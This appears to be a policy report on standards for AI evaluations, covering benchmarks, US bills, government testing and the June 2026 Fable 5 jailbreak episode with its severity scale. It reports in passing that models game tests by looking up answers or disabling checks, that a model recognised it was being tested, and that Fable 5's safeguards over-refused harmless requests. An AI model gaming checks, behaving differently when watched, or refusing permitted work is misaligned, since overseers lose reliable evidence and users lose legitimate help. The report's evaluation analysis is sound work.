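# Standards for AI evaluations used in policy and in decisions between institutions

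## What an AI evaluation is and what can be standardised about it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model or system whose result someone uses to support a claim about it, such as that it can write working software or that it refuses to help make a poison. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, governments run them to look for dangers, and companies run them to choose between products. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), tests of what models can do are almost ubiquitous, "though with greatly varying levels of rigor". The person who acts on a result often had no part in producing it. An official who reads that a model scored 50 per cent is relying on dozens of choices that other people made about what to ask, how to ask it and what to count as a right answer. A standard for AI evaluations is a written agreement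 about some of those choices.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Running a benchmark is one way to carry out an evaluation. Usage is not settled, though. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" in its 2026 *Best Practice* guide for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole exercise. According to a footnote in the guide, others call the single set a "benchmark" and the whole exercise an "evaluation". In August 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, in its call for comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026)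 draws a workable distinction between evaluation, which measures what a model does, and verification, which checks whether claims about the model hold, for instance through certification or audit.

It also matters whether an evaluation tests a model or a system. The model is the trained network. The system is the model together with its tools, instructions and safeguards, as people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that combines a model with content filters and a user interface. The same model may be used in a chatbot that blocks questions about malware and in a programming tool that can run code. Neither a test of the model alone nor a test of the chatbot can replace the other, because the first provides evidence about what somebody could get out of the model with the safeguards removed and the second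 about what an ordinary customer will encounter.

### The main kinds of evaluation

Evaluators usually start with automated question sets, in which a model answers a long list of questions and a program marks the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the program needs only an answer key. For open-ended questions, the grader is often a second language model working from a rubric, a written description of what an answer must contain to earn each mark. The International Network chose automated tests for its guide partly because new evaluators will probably begin with them, but it cautions that automating the marking encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine can mark easily.

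Agent tasks give the model a goal, some tools and a sealed-off computer to work on, and let it take many steps. The software around the model, called a scaffold, passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. The grader then checks the outcome, such as whether the repaired program runs. A poor scaffold can make a strong model look weak, so the score measures the model and scaffold together.

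In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to get past a system's safeguards and make it do something its developer has forbidden. There is usually no fixed list of test items, so a finding of no failures depends heavily on who the testers were, how long they tried and what access they had.

Human uplift studies measure how access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. Experimenters give some participants the model and others only a baseline, such as ordinary internet search, then compare how the groups do on the same task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains how to assign participants at random, so that a difference between the groups reflects access to the AI and not, say, the enthusiasm of people who chose to use it. The paper also shows that organisations use the word "uplift" differently. RAND, a US research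 organisation, applies it to any improvement in human performance that comes from AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute used it for the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another. Policymakers who compare uplift figures from different organisations may therefore be comparing different quantities.

Propensity tests measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. A model may be able to write abuse but almost never do it. The weakness of these tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that when Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked on the likelihood of being tested so often that Apollo concluded its results could not offer reliable evidence of alignment.

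### From purpose to decision: a worked example

Before testing whether a new model can find flaws in software, an evaluator needs to decide what the result is for, because different purposes call for different tests. An agency worried about attackers wants to know the most that skilled people could get out of the model. A bank that plans to scan its own code wants to know how well the model performs in everyday use at an ordinary price.

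The next part of an evaluation is its construct, the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Benchmarks for "finding flaws" in software can measure different abilities. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce flaws that somebody else has already found, using 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. Each agent gets a written description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and must produce a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, requires agents to discover a flaw, prove it with a working input and then write the repair, across 920 flaws in 139 projects. The agents tested were good at repairing flaws but much weaker at discovering and proving them. A headline about "AI and software flaws" could therefore be encouraging or alarming, depending on which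 stage the reporter had in mind.

The protocol is the full set of procedures for running and scoring the test. Shi and colleagues took their flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that throws random inputs at open-source programs until something breaks. They put the agent in the environment in which the software is built, restricted it from altering the test script, and let it retry up to a set budget of money or time. A first filter left about 1,400 candidate flaws, later ones left about 1,200 and then 800, and expert review left 615. The collection has since grown to 920. The selected flaws have clean fixes, occur in code with good tests, and are of a type that random inputs can expose. A flaw that shows one customer another customer's records without breaking the program might never enter such a collection. This limitation is reasonable for a test that other people can repeat, but an agency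 should know about it.

The International Network advises people running a test to start with small trial runs and keep full logs, because models sometimes score points without solving the task, by looking up answers online or disabling the check they were failing.

Scoring can be strict in evaluations that ask AI agents to trigger or repair software flaws. In *CyberGym*, the grader runs the agent's input on the program before and after the official repair to confirm that the input triggers the intended flaw. For repairs, *CyberGym-E2E* adds tests that the software's developers wrote, to catch a patch that removes the flaw by breaking the program.

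The statistic reduces hundreds of passes and failures to one number, and there is more than one legitimate way to calculate it. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of solving each flaw on each attempt has an average score of 30 per cent per attempt. If the evaluator allows five independent attempts and counts a flaw as solved when any of them works, the agent's expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The score is also subject to sampling error. A score of 460 out of 920 is 50 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 920), or about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 47 to 53 per cent. This calculation assumes that the 920 flaws are independent, which is doubtful because they come from only 139 projects.

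The report tells outsiders what the evaluator did. *Eval Factsheets*, a proposed template from 2025, sorts the necessary facts under five headings: who made the test and when, what it measures, where its data came from, how the evaluator ran it, and how reliable and valid it is. The decision comes last, when somebody compares the result with a threshold and releases the model, restricts it, buys it or does nothing.

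### What a standard can fix

Different kinds of standard attach to different steps.

| Step | What a standard can fix |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Vocabulary: recognised purposes, and a rule that the evaluator states one before testing |
| Construct | Vocabulary: a shared definition, such as discovering a flaw versus reproducing a known one |
| Protocol | Method: tools, budget, number of attempts, safeguards on or off |
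| Run | Method and competence: which logs to keep, and what skills and equipment the tester needs |
| Scoring | Method: what counts as a pass on each item, and how to check an automated grader |
| Statistic | Method: how to combine attempts and calculate uncertainty |
| Report | Reporting: the facts that every report must contain |
| Decision | Pass mark: the result at which something must happen |

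NIST lists agreement on basic concepts and terms among the purposes of AI standards, since evaluation methods cannot be compatible without it. The confusion over "uplift" suggests that this agreement is harder to reach than it might seem. Methods are harder to standardise than vocabulary, because the strictest protocol is not always the best one. The International Network recommends scoring every model identically but giving evaluators more freedom in how they prompt each one, since a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

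Unlike the rest of an evaluation, the pass mark depends on judgements that better measurement can inform but not settle. Two agencies can accept the same test, protocol and score of 50 per cent, yet one may restrict the model while the other does not. They may differ over how much harm to tolerate, the consequences of delay, or how quickly software owners can repair the flaws that a model finds. US Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, treats measuring capabilities and setting the threshold as separate tasks. It directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and it makes the Director of the National Security Agency responsible for determining the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

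Some thresholds are stated in words, with no agreed test for whether a system meets them. Many existing capability thresholds refer to increasing what people can do or to automating expert work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that these thresholds often don't specify whether the people used for comparison already have AI help. As everyday AI tools improve, that detail could determine whether a system meets the threshold.

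Standards also differ in force. Nobody is obliged to follow voluntary guidance, such as the draft on automated benchmarks that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published in January 2026. NIST's accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Participants agree on a consensus standard through the formal procedure of a standards body, such as ISO internationally or CEN-CENELEC in Europe. It too is optional until a contract or a law refers to it. A legal requirement binds those it covers whether or not they agree, but it may not contain a usable test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* excludes from its count any duty that states how often to audit but does not identify what the audit examines.

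### The position in 2024

Governments began to rely on evaluations before much of this existed. By mid-2024 the EU had passed its AI Act, which required developers to test general-purpose models for "systemic risks", and the UK and US governments had obtained voluntary promises of access for their new AI safety institutes. That July the London-based Ada Lovelace Institute published *Under the radar?* (2024), a study by Elliot Jones, Mahi Hardalupas and William Agnew. It examined whether governments could rely in this way on evaluations of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products.

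The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts: four from companies that develop AI models, four from independent evaluation organisations and eight from academia and civil society. They found no agreed terminology or set of methods. Some interviewees limited "evaluation" to tests of the model and its outputs, while others included its effects on people after release. Two described evaluation as part of auditing, and two others said the reverse. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each view was, but they do show that professionals in the field lacked a common language. The UK's own AI Safety Institute had conceded that the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice". Andrew Strait, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, spoke of "a lack of robust standards and practices" in comments reported by UKAuthority, a public-sector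 news site.

Another finding was that developers could choose which tests to run, or train a model on the test questions. Small later changes to a model could also undo its safety features, so a result might not hold for the version on sale. Interviewees also reported that evaluations did not always change what companies released.

The Ada Lovelace Institute advised policymakers to specify what they wanted to learn from evaluations, and to ask what each one targeted, who it was for and what action a given result would trigger. It suggested keeping some test data confidential to prevent gaming, but acknowledged that secrecy makes public accountability harder. It also called for public funding for the science of evaluation, a say for the people AI systems affect, and certification schemes and guaranteed access for third-party evaluators. The institute argued that the UK government should first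 work with industry on clearer standards, including specific metrics and capability limits, and then set its own mandatory requirements. Evaluations would still need to be combined with codes of practice, incident reporting and monitoring after release. The institute also ranked regulators' possible uses of evaluations by how workable they were at the time, with exploring risks in general first, investigating a particular model or company second, and licensing or compulsory testing before release last.

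## Which decisions rest on evaluation results, and why that creates demand for common standards

By December 2026, the US Congress was discussing compulsory testing before release, which had come last in the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 ranking. Members had made three proposals that would let the government block a model because of its evaluation results. Developers and government agencies were already using evaluations in less drastic decisions, and researchers were working out what buyers and insurers should learn from them.

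### Release under a developer's own framework

The developer usually makes the first decision. Many leading developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The company runs the tests, or has an outside evaluator run some of them, and its managers then release the model, add safeguards or wait. In 2026, the third-party evaluator METR tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with their developers, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims and add independence and expertise.

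A developer can understand its own test results without a common standard, but outsiders may take a release as a sign that the model passed some test without knowing which one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' frameworks, with scores from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere and a median of 18 per cent. The commitments were so vague that an outsider would struggle to predict what a company would do after a worrying result, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The grades cover only the written frameworks, and a company may be more careful than its framework requires. But a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so a good part of the shortfall lies in practices that at least one competitor has already adopted.

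Outsiders learn about the tests largely from the developer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) note in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that most frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, describe their safety evaluations in public model reports. These reports make outside review possible, but the developer decides how much of the method to include.

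### Government testing before release

In the United States, CAISI tests models before the public can use them. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements from 2024, which they renegotiated. Every major US frontier developer now takes part, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*).

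CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes. NIST describes the outcomes as "voluntary product improvements" and a better government understanding of AI capabilities, but it did not say how many of the evaluations led a developer to change anything.

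CAISI produces the result, but it is much less clear who in the government acts on it. The Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration in August which agencies evaluate a model's risk and which decide whether it may be released or exported and who may use it. The letter named seven bodies that might have a role, including CAISI, the National Security Agency and the National Security Council. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has in practice turned its voluntary framework into a licensing regime, although Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement.

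Other governments test models too. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with safety institutes or similar bodies that evaluate foundation models. Some of them already work together. For example, Korea and Singapore recently ran joint tests of whether AI agents leak data.

### Procurement and insurance

A public body buying an AI system has a narrower question than CAISI's, because it wants to know how well the system will do a particular job. The seller, or an evaluator the seller has hired, often supplies the answer. Suppose a city wants a system to answer residents' questions about benefits. One bidder reports 92 per cent accuracy on its own test questions and another reports 88 per cent on different ones. The city cannot tell which system is better, because the second set of questions may be harder. If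 the tender specified one test and one way of running it, the city could use the scores to help decide who gets the contract.

An insurer that covers a company against harm from its AI system would use evaluation results to decide whether to offer a policy and at what price. A score is useful for pricing only if it bears some relation to later claims. To find out whether it does, the insurer has to pool results from many clients over several years, which it cannot do if every client's evaluator measured something slightly different.

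Buyers and insurers are unlikely to see all the evidence behind an evaluation result, because some of it may be confidential material from the model's developer or from the company that uses the model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) deals with private bodies that check AI companies' safety claims. It recommends that the developer and the company using the model each receive the findings relevant to their own system but not the other's secrets, and that the same rule apply to evaluations for procurement and insurance. This is sensible, since few developers would cooperate otherwise, but it means that a buyer has to trust the evaluation procedure.

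### The bills before Congress

None of the three congressional proposals is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a programme of evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ over who does the testing and how much the government prescribes.

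| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Withhold the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Set safety standards and block the release of models that seem unacceptably dangerous |

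Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a test result could lead to a legal order. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, would have to retain a verification organisation for continuous assessment. If the organisation determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary determination, or for a renewable period of 90 days on a written finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

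A judge might therefore have to weigh an evaluation that neither the judge nor the Secretary had any part in. The verifier has to assess whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. No benchmark score translates directly into a measure of those benefits or that risk, so the legal test would not make the judge's task easier.

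The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act goes furthest. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), announced civil penalties for violations and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also let CAISI make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". To enforce such a bound, CAISI would need a measure of capability that is comparable across successive models, and probably across companies. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other provisions would take 18 months, which leaves some time to develop such a measure.

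Some advocacy groups had asked for much of this in a letter to the Senate on September 16. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, called for binding safety standards set by government rather than companies, and for mandatory, independent evaluations.

### Relying on a result without seeing it made

The city buying a benefits system and the Secretary of Commerce considering an emergency order must both rely on tests they didn't watch. This matters more now that evaluators test agents, whose results depend on the scaffold as well as the model, as OpenAI points out in its guidance on third-party evaluations. Two evaluators can use the same name for quite different tests.

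Repeating the evaluation is rarely an option either. The city has no access to a version of the model without safeguards, and probably employs nobody who could run the test. A national agency might have both the access and the staff, but the developer could well have replaced the model before the agency finished. A result is also of little use on its own, because the city has to compare it with the results for other bids, and the Secretary has to judge it against some idea of how much risk is too much.

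A common standard partly makes up for the reader not having seen the evaluation carried out. If a report states that the evaluator followed a known protocol, the reader knows roughly what the evaluator did and can compare the result with others produced in the same way. The governments in the International Network have this in mind. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that agreement among the institutes on how to measure should make evaluations more comparable.

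### What repeated testing costs

Without a shared method, each authority has reason to insist on its own test. Suppose six developers each release a new model, and ten authorities need evidence about all six. If no authority accepts a result produced for another, each developer must run ten test campaigns, for a total of 60. If every authority accepts the same result, the total is six. An eleventh authority would add six campaigns in the first case and none in the second.

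Authorities would get most of the saving well before all of them agreed. If the ten authorities formed two groups of five, each accepting results within the group, the total would be 12 campaigns. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) puts the number of frontier labs in the US debate at roughly five, and 11 jurisdictions have testing bodies. With these real figures, there would be about 55 campaigns if each jurisdiction insisted on its own and about five if they shared results.

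The number of authorities could also grow within a single country. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new verification and auditing duties for catastrophic risks. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer could face both federal and state demands for evidence.

The simple count exaggerates the saving, partly because authorities do not all need the same evidence. A model's behaviour in Korean, for example, matters more to a South Korean authority than to a Canadian one. The OECD site's roadmap accordingly recommends a balance between standardised and customised tests. Suppose all ten authorities could share 80 per cent of each campaign and the other 20 per cent had to be local. The developers would need 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 campaigns' worth of common testing and 60 × 0.2 = 12 of local testing, or 16.8 in total.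 That is still less than a third of 60, but most of it is local testing.

Repetition also has some value, because a second team might catch a mistake that the first one made. If ten authorities rely on one campaign, a mistake in it affects all ten. Two independent campaigns per model would bring the total to 12, which seems reasonable when the decision is whether to allow a release. This check works best when both teams test the same thing, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a difference between their results comes from a mistake or from a different method.

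*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* predicts that standardised evaluations will lower barriers for new companies and cut companies' costs, even if some countries make testing compulsory and others leave it voluntary. The paper gives no cost figures, but the prediction about new companies is plausible because a small developer would find it harder than Google to pay for ten evaluation campaigns.

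### Choosing the tester

When a developer chooses who tests its model, it has an incentive to choose the most lenient evaluator. This can distort the results even if everyone is honest. Suppose a model should fail, but each of four evaluators, using its own protocol, has a 20 per cent chance of passing it. A developer that commits to one evaluator in advance has a 20 per cent chance of an undeserved pass. If it can try all four and show only the best result, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, assuming the evaluators' errors are independent. Evaluators who want repeat business also have a reason to become more lenient, which would raise each evaluator's chance of passing the model above 20 per cent.

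Many developers may soon have to make this choice. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors.

Supporters of licensed private verifiers think competition will help. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the FRONTIER Act, argues that each verifier would build a track record and could lose its licence for biased or shoddy work. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Freedman wants a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes.

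The foundation is probably right that no developer wants a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. That would push verifiers to be quick, skilled and cheap, but it gives them no reason to be strict with the company that pays them. The risk of losing their licence does, but only if the Commerce Department can tell good work from shoddy work, which requires an agreed description of good work. The bill's July version seems to address this need. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, that version would require a new under secretary to write minimum requirements for assessments, rules on conflicts of interest and grounds for losing a licence within 180 days.

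Under government testing, developers would not choose who tests their models. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The institute also warns that a requirement to pass an assessment before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece from June 2026, argues that private verifiers are preferable to a better-funded CAISI because the necessary tests do not exist yet. That is a fair reason to let many people try to invent tests, but a weaker reason to license verifiers, since the government would have little to judge them by without accepted tests.

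A common standard leaves evaluators less room to be lenient, because it fixes choices they would otherwise make themselves. It can also require the developer to disclose every evaluation campaign it commissioned, including those that went badly. The developer would still prefer the more lenient of two evaluators, but the difference between them would be smaller.

### Whether results change decisions

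All of this assumes that somebody acts on the results. Interviewees told the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024 that companies did not always do so. A larger study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, November 18, 2026), has since tried to count how often they do. It examines 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

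The researchers classed 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. They then searched for a public company response to each of 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk. They counted only specific and proportionate measures, such as a change to the model or a new restriction on access, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

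The 86 per cent is best read as a measure of how often outsiders cannot confirm that an evaluation made a difference. It does not show that companies ignored those findings, because the study counts a company as not having responded if it fixed a problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator. Any improvements that followed CAISI's private feedback would be missing for the same reason. The study also covers only published findings, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes exit clauses that let a developer stop an evaluator from publishing adverse results.

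Better measurement may not lead to better decisions by itself, because for most of the period the researchers studied, hardly anyone had a duty to respond to an outside evaluator. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and they recommend formal arrangements for access, for response, and for checking later that the company has fixed the problem. A common test would make it harder for a company to dismiss a finding by blaming the evaluator's unusual method, but it would not oblige the company to reply.

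INESIA, the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, has published advice on what to prioritise when time, computing power, access and expertise are short. According to AISI's summary, it advises evaluators to establish first what decision the work will inform, who will make it and which results would change the next step. If the city in the earlier example has already signed its contract, or would buy the same system whatever the score, a careful evaluation of the bidders is wasted effort. INESIA also recommends starting with lightweight tests and investigating further only where they find a signal.

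## Decisions taken without a shared public standard

In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market without first saying what evidence would lead it to do so. By August it had finished a framework for reviewing new models before release, but it then declined to publish it. Outsiders have found both decisions hard to judge, partly because there was no shared public standard. The rest of the difficulty came from haste and politics, which a standard would not have prevented.

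### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. On June 26 the government let a select group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Fortune (2026), the group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies.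 The government lifted the controls on June 30, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day.

The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and sold access to Fable 5 through its cloud service. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concerns to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, a Just Security essay from the day after the order.

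Little is known about what the government thought the finding showed. When it issued the order, it did not publish the text, its reasons or the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one so broadly.

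Most of the public evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that the problem was small. The company gave weaker models the same work. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found everything Fable 5 had found, and all eight weaker models that Anthropic names could produce the most serious result in the Amazon report. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing they couldn't already get from other products.

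Anthropic also argued that the safeguard had failed only where failure did little harm. It had set Fable 5 to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. Anthropic calls these extra refusals a safety margin, and says the Amazon technique got past refusals within that margin but not refusals of the dangerous requests beyond it. However, Anthropic drew the margin's boundary itself, and the government has not published its own view of where the finding fell.

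The two sides may have been measuring different things. It was clear in June that someone could get round a safeguard. Measuring how much an attacker gains by doing so requires a comparison with what other tools can do, and Anthropic said the attacker gained nothing. Officials may have acted on the bypass alone, or they may have had further, undisclosed evidence. The two sides had no agreed document specifying which measurement should count. Anthropic later complained, correctly but also in its own interest, that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

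People who find such problems have the opposite complaint. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes the experience of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. Gleave writes that developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and do not promise to act at all. FAR.AI is an interested party too, since it would gain from stronger duties on developers. Still, its experience fits with Anthropic's. Without a shared scale for severity, developers can understate a finding as easily as governments can overstate it.

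### How the controls ended, and who paid

Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a small AI system that screens what users ask and what the model produces. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure is for one known technique and doesn't measure how likely the classifier is to stop the next one.

CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this verdict comes from Anthropic's announcement, which gives none of CAISI's figures. The verdict is also hard to reconcile with the order, because the reported bypass seems a weak reason to withdraw the product if the original safeguards were already that strong. If they were not, the public would want to know what CAISI measured. Enterprise AI World's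 *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The quoted statement mentions no test that the model had to pass, so another developer in the same position would learn very little from it about how to get its own model back on sale.

Much of the harm fell on customers, who had no part in the dispute. Fable 5, which Anthropic had described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, was unavailable for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Allied governments also lost access to Mythos 5. Many of them were already relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to former White House adviser Dean Ball, whose criticism Just Security reports.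 The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight".

Some of the disruption continued after the models returned. The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 passed each blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The problem seems to have eased since. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as those of the previous model. If both statements are right and the two models faced similar requests, at least 55 per cent of the requests the previous model blocked must have been harmless, because otherwise the new model would be letting dangerous ones through.

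### What a standard would have changed in June

A public severity scale would probably have shown within days whether the government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts or about what the facts meant. It could also have given Anthropic a condition to meet, so that both sides knew when the controls should end.

A shared public standard would not have determined the remedy. A ban on foreigners matched the danger poorly, because a malicious user may hold any passport. The ban most likely took that form because export law was the available tool. Just Security's legal analysis suggests that Commerce may have only one-off private orders to use until the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. The order's immediate effect resulted from haste. A few days' notice might have allowed Anthropic to restrict some users without cutting off all of them, and would have given someone time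 to run the comparison with weaker models before the shutdown, when it could still have affected the decision.

Whether politics influenced the order is harder to assess. In February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Just Security reports speculation, without proof, that the government was singling the company out. This can't be tested because the order is secret. Others partly blame Anthropic. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, said that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had brought this on with "fear mongering". Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of models by qualified third parties.

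The government had also given up one source of evidence in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the previous administration's order on AI. The order included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect developers' red-teaming results. Just Security argues, in an essay critical of the administration, that the scheme was designed to reveal the kind of risk officials were now reacting to. Officials might have been able to compare the Amazon finding with reports from several developers, although red-teaming results would have been hard to compare without a common method.

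### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version soon afterwards, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with levels from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria.

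| Criterion | What the assessor judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works for | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
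| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns it into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers may then raise the level, for example if there is no quick fix or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it worse, but they may not lower it. This guards against a developer downplaying its own problem, at least after scoring.

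Adding scores makes sense if each one is roughly logarithmic, as Anthropic implies by calling the scale "logarithmic in spirit". Adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities, so a jailbreak that is ten times as useful to an attacker and works on ten times as many targets counts as about a hundred times as bad. But a score of zero on a logarithmic scale means a factor of one rather than no harm, so a worthless jailbreak could still score points for being easy to use and find. The draft prevents this with a separate rule that a jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been.

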